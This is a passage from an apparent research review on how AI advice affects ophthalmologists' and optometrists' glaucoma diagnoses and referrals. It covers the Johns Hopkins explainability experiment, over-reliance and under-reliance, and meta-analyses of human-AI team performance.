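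Other evidence on visual explanations is less encouraging. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found that heat maps from networks that diagnose glaucoma were hard to interpret and often highlighted different parts of the optic disc from those that doctors consider important. In the macular degeneration study *Impact of AI enhanced three dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment* (2026), AI markings on OCT scans did not significantly change reviewers' assessments (odds ratio 1.08, P = 0.229). Agreement between reviewers remained low, at 0.42 with the markings and 0.40 without, where 1 is perfect agreement.

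The review *Augmented Decisions* describes a dashboard that adds predictions of future visual field loss to a patient's records. Clinicians considered it usable, but this does not show that it made their decisions more accurate.

### Comparing separate groups of doctors

Researchers can also avoid repeat readings by giving AI to only some doctors. Wu, Qian and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial at a Chinese screening centre, reported in *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*. They randomly assigned 668 people to 16 ophthalmologists, half of whom used EyeFM, a system that combines eye images with text. Doctors with EyeFM diagnosed 92.2% of patients correctly, compared with 75.4% for doctors without it. Referral decisions were correct for 92.2% of patients when doctors had EyeFM and 80.5% when they did not.

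Practice on the same cases cannot explain these differences. But with only eight doctors in each group, a few who were unusually good or bad could have affected the result. The trial also mainly covered retinal diseases. *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* lists glaucoma among the conditions the trial covered, but the overall figures do not show whether glaucoma diagnosis improved. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, note that the trial took place at a single centre and did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

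Some published results for "AI plus doctor" do not come from doctors who saw AI advice. Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, recorded the verdicts of first-year residents and an AI system separately at a hospital in Mexico City. They then calculated what would happen if a patient counted as a glaucoma suspect whenever either of them said so. The percentages correspond to these counts for 245 patients:

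| | Suspects found, out of 46 | False alarms, out of 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 23 (50.0%) | 19 (9.5%) |
| AI | 29 (63.0%) | 11 (5.5%) |
| Either | 37 (80.4%) | 27 (13.6%) |

The combination found 14 more suspects than the residents alone, with eight more false alarms. In practice, residents would achieve this only if they accepted every positive result from the AI and kept their own positive findings when the AI's result was negative. A cup-to-disc ratio of 0.6 was enough to classify a patient as a suspect, so many of the 46 may not have had glaucoma. The AI also rated the images too poor to measure the ratio in 38% of all 435 patients in the study.

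### Whether less experienced doctors gain more

The trainees in Japan gained more from correct advice but were also more vulnerable to wrong advice. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit at all levels of experience. With help from a system called ReVision, 33 ophthalmologists raised their accuracy at diagnosing several eye diseases from 58.4% to 73.2%.

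The least experienced doctors do not always gain the most from AI advice. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists diagnosed written cases, then revised their answers after reading the output of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. AMIE listed possible diagnoses with the arguments for and against each. One resident, one fellow (a doctor training in a subspecialty) and one consultant diagnosed each of the 100 cases.

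| First-choice diagnosis correct | Before AMIE | After AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

The residents started with the highest accuracy and had the least room to improve. They may have started highest because the researchers chose the conditions partly from the syllabus of an American specialist exam, and residents are closer to such exams than consultants are. Averaged over the three groups, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 87.3%, above AMIE's own 83.0%. The doctors revised their list of diagnoses in 32.3% of the 300 assessments, but the number of assessments with the right first choice rose by only 11. Many of the other revisions did not affect whether the first choice was right. Only 11 of the 100 cases were about glaucoma, so the study provides little evidence on whether AMIE would help with that disease.

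## How AI advice changes optometrists' urgent referrals

The Johns Hopkins experiment with 87 optometrists is the most detailed test of how AI advice affects referral urgency. The optometrists chose the right urgency for 51% of patients on their own and for 60% with AI advice, while the AI alone was right for 80% (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*).

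The researchers also wanted to know whether optometrists use advice better when they can see the reasons for it. Optometrists rely on clinical experience and what they know about the patient's circumstances. A specialist centre's records include far more patients who went on to have surgery than an optometrist sees, but an AI trained on those records may depend on assumptions that do not hold in an ordinary practice. An explanation might help an optometrist notice when that happens.

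The team released a preprint in 2024, before the journal article was published. The preprint's title, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, is more favorable to explanations than the journal article is. The preprint also breaks the results down by type of advice.

### Twenty patients and four kinds of support

Each optometrist judged 20 patient records, choosing for each patient between referral to a glaucoma specialist within three months, referral in three to twelve months, and no referral for now. The right answer depended on whether and when the patient later had glaucoma surgery, so a sensible referral could count as a mistake.

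The optometrists judged five records with each kind of support:

- **No AI.** They saw only the patient's record. These cases always came first.
- **AI advice alone.** They also saw which of the three options the AI recommended.
- **AI advice with its top three factors.** They saw the recommendation and the three measurements that had most influenced it.
- **AI advice with a scorecard.** They saw how a simpler model had added up points to reach its recommendation.

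The researchers chose the patients so that the AI was right about four of the five in each assisted set. All three kinds of advice were therefore equally accurate, so any difference in the optometrists' results should come from how the AI presented its advice or from the particular patients in the set.

### A transformer and a scorecard

The advice came from two models, both trained to predict surgery. One was a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should affect the interpretation of the others, so it can combine signs from distant parts of the image.

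Wang and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the optometrist experiment, describe in detail how such a model predicts surgery. It does not use a photograph. Instead, a program arranges the patient's test results as an image:

1. The program places 54 values from the visual field test, and the thickness of the nerve fibre layer in 12 "clock hours" and four quadrants around the optic disc, on grids of 12 by 12 points. A value's position on the grid reflects its position in the eye.
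2. It stacks three grids, like the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph.
3. The transformer converts the stack into a list of numbers that summarise the pattern of damage.
4. The program adds 17 ordinary measurements, including eye pressure, sharpness of vision, mean deviation and age. The last layers of the network turn everything into a probability of surgery within a certain period.

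Wang and colleagues trained the network on 60% of the eyes, adjusted it using another 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. It predicted surgery within three months with an AUROC of 0.92. Logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached 0.83 with the same information, so the patterns that the transformer can detect seem to help predict surgery.

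The scorecard in the optometrist experiment gave up some of this accuracy to make the calculation visible. A scorecard starts from a fixed number of points. Each finding then adds or subtracts points according to the range it falls in, and the total determines the recommendation. In one example, the calculation was:

470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342

A total score of 342 meant an urgent referral. The five findings changed the score by 128 points, and one measurement accounted for 55 of those points, or 43%. An optometrist who doubted that measurement could see how much it affected the score. If a repeat test gave a result in a range worth no points, the total would be 397, and the optometrist could check whether the recommendation still held.

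On a separate test set, the transformer was correct for 77% of eyes and the scorecard for 71%, according to the preprint. This difference did not show in the experiment because of how its patients were chosen. A service choosing between the two would have to weigh the transformer's six-point advantage in accuracy against any benefit optometrists get from being able to follow the scorecard's calculation.

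### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

The top three factors were a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate calculation after the model had made its prediction. The scorecard was a built-in explanation, because the points the optometrist saw were the ones that produced the recommendation.

Wang and colleagues used SHAP, a common post-hoc method, for their models. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the measurements. Because the effect of one measurement can depend on the others, SHAP adds the measurements in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes.

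Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of surgery using only eye pressure and mean deviation. Its average prediction is 40%, and its prediction for one patient is 63%.

| Order | Change from eye pressure | Change from mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 40% to 50%: +10 | 50% to 63%: +13 |
| Mean deviation first | 58% to 63%: +5 | 40% to 58%: +18 |
| **Average** | **+7.5** | **+15.5** |

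The two averages add up to 23 percentage points, the difference between 40% and 63%. An explanation of this prediction would list mean deviation first and eye pressure second.

Wang and colleagues show the model's predictions for two real eyes, compared with an average prediction of 40%. For one eye, the model predicted a 63% chance of surgery within three months, just above its threshold of 60%. The most influential measurements included mean deviation, average nerve fibre layer thickness and how uneven the loss was across the visual field. For the other eye, the prediction was 9%, mainly because of rim size, cup-to-disc ratio and eye pressure. A glaucoma specialist would find these reasons familiar. Across all patients, eye pressure had the most influence on the three-month prediction.

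But a list of three measurements leaves a lot out. Wang and colleagues think their model probably also uses the spatial relationship between the visual field and the nerve fibre layer. An optometrist who reads "high eye pressure" cannot tell whether the model also responded to a pattern of matching damage, or to something irrelevant. The scorecard avoids this problem because it shows its whole calculation. However, a complete account of how a model reached its recommendation does not show that the recommendation is right. The scorecard in the experiment was wrong about one patient in five, even though its arithmetic was equally clear for all patients.

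Built-in explanations are also possible for images. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The network analyses small patches of a fundus photograph separately, then averages the evidence from all of them, so the doctor can see which patches contributed the strongest evidence to the decision. On the test photographs that ophthalmologists had annotated, 96% of the regions that the network highlighted contained a visible sign of the disease, such as a haemorrhage, a higher percentage than for post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary network.

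### What the advice changed

The optometrists were more accurate with every kind of advice, but none of the three brought them close to the AI's 80%.

| | No AI | AI advice alone | With top three factors | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right urgency | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |

In a set of five patients, the average optometrist was right about 2.5 of them without AI and 3.0 with it. The AI was right about four, and random guessing would give 1.7.

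Most of the improvement came from the recommendation itself. Advice without any explanation raised accuracy by seven percentage points, and the scorecard added another four, which could easily be due to chance. The 87 optometrists each judged five patients with each kind of support, making 435 decisions per kind. If those decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from the scorecard being 2.5 points worse than plain advice to 10.5 points better. Gomez and colleagues conclude that explanations did not improve performance.

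The advice also changed the kinds of mistake optometrists made. Without AI, the over-referral rate was 49% and the under-referral rate was 27%. With the scorecard, over-referral fell to 38%, the only statistically significant fall for any kind of advice. Under-referral fell to about 20% with AI, but not significantly.

These rates cannot both be shares of all decisions, because 49% and 27% add up to 76%, while only 49% of the unassisted decisions were wrong. They make sense if each rate covers only the patients for whom that mistake was possible. An optometrist cannot over-refer a patient who needs an urgent referral, or under-refer one who needs no referral. If each of the three answers was right for a third of the patients, both mistakes were possible for two thirds of them. The total error rate would then be:

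2/3 × 49% + 2/3 × 27% = 51%

That is close to the actual 49%. The same calculation for the scorecard, using 38% and 20%, gives 39%. The actual error rate was 38%.

The fall in under-referral may matter more than the statistically significant fall in over-referral, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. Among 100 patients whom an optometrist could over-refer and 100 whom an optometrist could under-refer, the scorecard would prevent 11 over-referrals and about seven under-referrals. If an under-referral does 20 times as much harm as an over-referral, nearly all the potential benefit to patients would come from preventing under-referrals (about 140 units of harm avoided, compared with 11).

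A fall in over-referral is still useful where specialists have long queues. An AI can increase the number of urgent patients optometrists find just by making them refer everyone sooner, but here both error rates fell, which suggests that the advice did not simply make the optometrists more cautious.

### Confidence, trust and workload

According to the preprint, the optometrists did not report more confidence in their decisions with AI support, or more trust in the AI. The support did not increase their workload, and they reported fewer difficulties with the task. They thought the scorecard was more useful and promising than the other kinds of advice, and believed they had taken it into account more.

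People may not use advice the way they say they do. The optometrists agreed with wrong advice most often when they saw the top three factors, not when they saw the scorecard. A service that asks its staff which system they rely on most could therefore get the wrong answer.

The optometrists may have been right not to feel more confident, because they were still wrong about two patients in five. But if an AI raises accuracy without helping people recognise which of their decisions are right, they have little basis for choosing which patients to check again.

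### What the explanations changed

Each assisted set contained one wrong recommendation. Most optometrists agreed with it, and more did so when they saw an explanation.

| | AI advice alone | With top three factors | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the wrong recommendation | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Number of optometrists, out of 87 | 67 | 80 | 74 |

Some of these optometrists would have chosen the same wrong answer without AI, since they were wrong about half the patients when they worked alone. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than the percentages. Thirteen more optometrists agreed with the wrong recommendation when they saw the top three factors than when they saw no explanation.

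Gomez and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations increased over-reliance on wrong recommendations. They also found that both kinds of explanation brought the optometrists' decisions closer to the AI's, which they attribute partly to anchoring. They think the explanations made optometrists less certain about when to trust the AI. The preprint describes part of the same pattern more favourably, saying that optometrists were more likely to depart from the AI's recommendations when there was no explanation, but whether departing is good depends on whether the recommendation is right.

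One possible reason for the result is that the explanations contained little new evidence, since the optometrists already had the patient's measurements. If the AI recommends urgent referral because of high eye pressure, the optometrist learns that the pressure affected the recommendation but nothing more about the patient. The explanation sounds sensible even when the recommendation is wrong, because high pressure does make surgery more likely. This can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive without helping the optometrist find the mistake.

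A highlighted haemorrhage is different because a doctor can check the photograph for it. Djoumessi and colleagues tested their retinopathy network with six ophthalmologists, who judged 60 photographs without AI, 60 with its prediction, and 60 with its prediction and boxes around the suspicious regions. As in the optometrist experiment, the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy, here at 75%. The boxes added little overall but helped with mild disease, which is the hardest to see. With the system's support, accuracy on mild cases improved by 17.5% and doctors took about 25% less time.

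This evidence is promising but weak. Three of the six ophthalmologists were authors of the paper and had also marked the signs of disease used to test the network's highlighted regions. The task was also easier to explain than a glaucoma referral, because a box on a photograph can mark signs of retinopathy but cannot show that a patient will need an operation within three months.

Adding explanations to AI advice has had mixed results among dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations added. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did not change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed earlier experiments, found no improvement from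 explanations among expert dermatologists in a dataset from 2024. The optometrist experiment was too small to detect a gain of about three points, like the one in the melanoma study.

Explanations could improve average accuracy without helping people recognise mistakes. In the experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against interpreting these results as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

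An explanation that only makes optometrists agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is usually right. Suppose it leads them to follow the AI for 10 more patients in every 100, and the AI is right for eight of those 10. The optometrists gain eight right answers and lose at most two. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation might not improve accuracy. The scorecard's four-point advantage, even if it is real, might therefore disappear with a less accurate model.

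### The unassisted cases always came first

As in the Japanese and Chinese experiments with ophthalmologists, practice may account for part of the nine-point improvement, because nobody judged the later cases without AI. The optometrists may also have been more tired by then, which would have made the advice look less helpful than it was. Practice and tiredness are less likely to distort the comparison between plain advice and explanations, because all the assisted cases came after the unassisted ones.

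The benefit of advice can also change as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide it into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first receives advice. The habituation effect is the further change in people who have received advice on every earlier case. If advice raises accuracy by 10 points at first, but people gradually start to ignore it and lose 4 of those points, the total effect is 6 points. The total effect could instead grow over time if people learn which recommendations to trust.

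Fifteen assisted cases are too few to show what would happen after months of use. An optometrist might come to trust the recommendations more as they become routine, or less after an obvious mistake. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

In one proposed design, researchers randomly assign some participants to receive advice throughout, some to receive none, and others to start or stop receiving it at different points. In the optometrist experiment, a group without advice would have shown how much people improved through practice. Optometrists who started receiving advice late would have shown whether the first recommendation had the same effect as the fifteenth. However, dividing participants among so many schedules makes each comparison less precise, and 87 optometrists might not be enough.

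### How the AI would do with other patients

The researchers chose patients so that the AI would be right 80% of the time, which let them compare the kinds of advice fairly. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how well the AI would perform in a clinic. One mistake per set is also very little evidence about how optometrists respond to mistakes, because some wrong recommendations are obvious and others are convincing. When the wrong recommendation came with the top three factors, 92% of optometrists agreed with it, but that figure might have been 70% with a different patient in the set.

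A more serious problem appeared in the wider test set, where the transformer recognised only 35% of the eyes that needed surgery within three months, even though it was right about 77% of eyes overall. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these misses because urgent cases can be a small part of a test set. If one eye in ten is urgent, missing 65% of those eyes lowers overall accuracy by only 6.5 points.

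Wang and colleagues' separate model for surgery within three months found 84% of such eyes. Its task was easier because it only had to separate eyes that had surgery in that period from eyes that never had it, without distinguishing surgery at two months from surgery at five. The researchers also chose its threshold to maximize sensitivity plus specificity, and its specificity was 82%. A service could probably make a three-way model find more urgent patients by lowering the threshold for an urgent recommendation, but this would also cause more false alarms.

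The low sensitivity matters because optometrists so often agreed with wrong advice. At 35% sensitivity, the transformer would classify 65 of every 100 patients who need surgery within three months as less urgent than they are. If optometrists accepted this wrong advice as often as they did in the experiment, they would under-refer 50 of the 100 with plain advice (77% of 65) and 60 with the top three factors (92% of 65). Without AI, they under-referred 27% of the patients for whom under-referral was possible.

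This calculation is only a warning, because the mistakes in the experiment may have been different. Patients the AI misses are probably also difficult for optometrists, who would under-refer some of them anyway. But it shows that AI advice could lower under-referral among the 20 chosen patients while raising it in practice.

False alarms would also be more common outside a specialist centre. In Wang and colleagues' data for the three-month model, 404 of the 1,477 eyes (27%) had surgery within three months, and 64% of the model's positive predictions were right. If only 20 of 1,000 patients with known or suspected glaucoma in an optometrist's practice needed surgery within three months, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 17 of them and wrongly flag 176 others. Only 9% of its urgent recommendations would be right. Some of those 176 patients might still benefit from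 seeing a specialist, but not all of them would need an appointment within three months.

The model also requires a reliable visual field test and OCT scan from the same visit, which some practices cannot provide. It does not use the patient's medication or surgical history, which Wang and colleagues hope to add. A patient with an eye pressure of 28 mmHg who has never been treated may only need to start treatment, while one with the same pressure who already takes several kinds of drops may be running out of alternatives to surgery. An optometrist who knows the patient's treatment and sees that the AI's recommendation is based mainly on eye pressure would have good reason to adjust the recommendation.

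## Why clinicians with AI can do worse than the AI alone

The ophthalmologists in Japan and the optometrists in the Johns Hopkins experiment did better with AI advice than without it, but both would have done better still by following every recommendation. Looking separately at their decisions when the advice was right and when it was wrong shows where they lost accuracy.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and anchoring

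The same clinician can over-rely on AI in one case, by following wrong advice when their own judgement would have been right, and under-rely on it in the next, by rejecting correct advice.

Anchoring means staying too close to a suggestion seen before making up one's own mind. It can be partial. Suppose an optometrist would have estimated a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.5, sees an AI estimate of 0.8 and writes down 0.7. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure for such cases, the weight of advice:

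weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Here it is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%. If the true ratio is 0.5, the patient's record now contains two thirds of the AI's error.

For a choice such as "refer" or "do not refer", researchers can compare the clinician's first answer with the final one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Clinician keeps the first answer | Clinician switches to the advice |
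|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

When the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance, because the clinician would probably have given it anyway.

Many experiments count how often people agree with wrong advice without recording their first answer, so the count can include people who would have made the same mistake alone. In the optometrist experiment, 77% agreed with the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation. If that patient was of average difficulty, and the optometrists' unaided mistakes split evenly between the two wrong options, about 25% would have chosen the same wrong answer alone. The advice would then account for about 52 of the 77 percentage points. But an AI may make mistakes on the same patients who mislead people.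 If 70% would have made the same mistake unaided, the advice would account for only seven points. Some optometrists may also have switched from one wrong answer to the other, which isn't over-reliance either.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers know what the person would have predicted before seeing the AI's advice. The Japanese study comes closer to meeting this assumption, because its doctors had graded the same photographs at least a week earlier. However, its published averages do not show how many correct first answers the doctors changed to wrong ones after wrong advice. Even that count would include some chance changes, because the Australian optometrists who looked at a photograph twice without AI gave a different answer roughly 18% of the time.

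Stronger evidence of over-reliance comes from mammography. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. The drop was smaller among more experienced radiologists but did not disappear. Unless the images with wrong suggestions were much harder to read, the radiologists would not have made most of those mistakes alone.

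A clinician cannot avoid both problems just by following advice more or less often. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no recommendations for 100 patients and is right about 80, and the clinician follows 80 recommendations and rejects 20. The clinician's accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if all 20 rejected recommendations were right, to 100%, if all 20 were wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that this range narrows as people follow the AI more, until they always follow it and their accuracy equals the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

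### When the pair beats the AI

Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let a be the share of decisions clinicians get right when the advice is right, and r the share they get right when it is wrong. The clinician's assisted accuracy, T, is the sum of two parts. In a share p of cases the advice is right, and the clinician is right in a share a of those. In the remaining 1 − p the advice is wrong, and the clinician is right in a share r:

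T = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy gives:

T − p = (1 − p)·r − p·(1 − a)

The first term is the share of cases in which the clinician corrects the AI's mistake. The second is the share in which the clinician rejects a right answer. The pair beats the AI only if the corrections outnumber the rejections:

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

For the ophthalmologists in Japan, the AI's advice was right 70% of the time. Kashiwagi and colleagues report that the doctors were right 63.9% of the time with right advice and 47.9% with wrong advice. Per 100 photographs, the doctors therefore corrected about 14 of the AI's mistakes (0.30 × 0.479 = 0.144) and rejected about 25 of its right answers (0.70 × 0.361 = 0.253).

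For the optometrists, p was 0.80, but a and r have to be estimated from other published figures. With plain advice, 77% agreed with the wrong recommendation, so at most 23% were right about that patient, which means r was at most 0.23. Since overall accuracy was 58%, a must lie between about 0.67 and 0.73. The published rates of agreement narrow the estimates to about 0.71 for a and 0.07 for r. With the scorecard, the same method gives about 0.78 for a and almost zero for r.

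| | Ophthalmologists | Optometrists, advice alone | Optometrists, scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (p) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right when advice is right (a) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Right when advice is wrong (r) | 0.48 | 0.07 | About 0 |
| AI mistakes corrected, per 100 | 14 | 1 | About 0 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| Assisted accuracy (T) | 59% | 58% | 62% |

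The optometrists followed the AI's advice slightly less often when it was right than when it was wrong (71% against 77% with no explanation, and 78% against 85% with the scorecard). On these figures, they could not tell which recommendations to reject.

That conclusion is fragile because it is calculated from rounded averages, and a change of one percentage point in *a* changes *r* by four points. Each condition also had only one wrong recommendation.

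The calculation gives a more reliable estimate of the size of the losses. If the optometrists with plain advice had corrected every wrong recommendation but still rejected 29% of the right ones, their accuracy would have reached only 77%. If they had accepted all the right advice and handled the wrong advice as before, it would have reached 81%. Under-reliance therefore accounts for most of the gap, although over-reliance gets more attention. Some of the under-reliance may have been sensible, since the right answers depended on later surgery.

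Doctors in general medicine leave good AI advice unused too. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with an AI assistant scored below the best language models working alone. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their answers. If they had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual answers and the assistant. Physicians who used the assistant averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case.

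The rule is simpler for a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer. The pair beats the AI only if more than half of the clinician's rejections are of wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of all trials and were right to do so in 9.7% of all trials. This means 32% of their rejections were of wrong advice, compared with the 25% expected from rejecting advice at random.

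Participants in that experiment followed 67.8% of the correct advice when it came in its simplest form and 77.4% when it came in its richest form, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

### What a more accurate AI would change

The next table shows how accurate clinicians would be with AI support if the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and they responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiments.

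| AI alone | Ophthalmologists | Optometrists, advice alone | Optometrists, scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59% | 52% | 55% |
| 80% | 61% | 58% | 62% |
| 95% | 63% | 68% | 74% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 70% to 95% would improve the accuracy of the ophthalmologists' decisions by only four percentage points. For every 100 photographs, they would then correct about two of the AI's mistakes and reject 34 of its correct answers.

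A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. An AI that is 95% accurate makes only five mistakes per 100 answers. A clinician who corrected all five but rejected six right answers would still do worse than the AI. To beat it, a clinician who corrected the same share of mistakes as the ophthalmologists did would have to accept more than 97% of its right answers, compared with about 80% if the AI were 70% accurate.

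Solving the condition for p gives the accuracy below which the pair does better than the AI:

p < r / (r + 1 − a)

This is 57% using the ophthalmologists' figures and 19% using the optometrists' figures for plain advice. The 19% is worse than guessing among three options.

In practice, a and r would change. Clinicians who knew that an AI was right 95% of the time would probably reject less of its advice, so a would rise. But r might fall, because people who expect good advice may stop checking it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A clinician who copied all of the AI's advice would be only as accurate as the AI, so their involvement would take time without improving accuracy.

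### Pooled evidence from other experiments

The same pattern appears across many kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Values around 0.2 are considered small and values around 0.5 medium.

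| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for glaucoma referral, because the AI in the optometrist experiment far outperformed the optometrists. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one research team's experiments on two tasks, in each of which the AI was right 73% of the time. At classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

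These averages cover doctors, students and paid online workers doing very different tasks, and the results varied widely. Using whichever of the two did better in each experiment as the standard also sets it slightly too high, because the better score was sometimes partly due to luck.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with newer experiments on generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

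In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas. They scored each stated probability by its distance from the truth, so a clinician who put the chance of disease at 70% for a patient who had it earned 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. In the melanoma study, AI advice raised the dermatologists' average score by 0.084 without explanations and by 0.071 with them. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, which may have affected their later answers.

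*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In three of the seven, clinicians with AI advice did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

In all seven studies, when clinicians switched to the AI's answer, the AI was right more often than wrong. The successful and unsuccessful studies differed in how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer. In the four unsuccessful studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians overall, and clinicians who kept their own answer were right no more often than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from making the corrections that would improve on its answers.

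Both studies that used real AI systems were among the three successes, compared with only one of the five that used simulated advice. This may be chance, since one of the two real-system studies tested just seven orthopaedic surgeons on 12 X-rays. But it fits the idea that clinicians can learn or guess where a real system is weak, which they cannot do when researchers place the mistakes at random.

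### Judging first and other remedies

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice should prevent them from anchoring on it, and may make them think harder about the case. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes over-reliance to superficial engagement with advice and its explanations, and argues that support that makes people think will help them reject wrong suggestions. Recording the first answer would also let a service measure reliance properly.

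The drawback of judging a case before seeing the AI's advice is that people can anchor on their own answer and reject advice that would have helped. This matters because under-reliance on the AI caused most of the loss in the two glaucoma experiments. A meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians gained more when they considered the case and the advice together than when they judged first, but that clinician and AI together seldom beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, according to the abstract reproduced in *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on the HIFA health information forum.

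The order may affect agreement more than accuracy. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians used a diagnostic system called PULSE either in sequence or alongside their own reasoning. Accuracy improved by similar amounts either way, but physicians who used PULSE alongside their reasoning agreed with it less. Judging first is therefore a reasonable choice where wrong AI advice is the main concern, but there is no good evidence that it would bring optometrists closer to an AI that is usually right.

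Explanations and confidence scores have not consistently helped. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the experiments that used them may have differed in other ways. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in one task, showing the AI's prediction improved accuracy, but adding an explanation made people more confident and no more accurate. People recovered from the AI's mistakes most often when they saw its predicted probabilities, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

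A more promising approach is to divide the work so that the clinician does not repeat what the AI does well. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but far too uncertain to show a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to people alone and to whichever of people or AI performed better alone.

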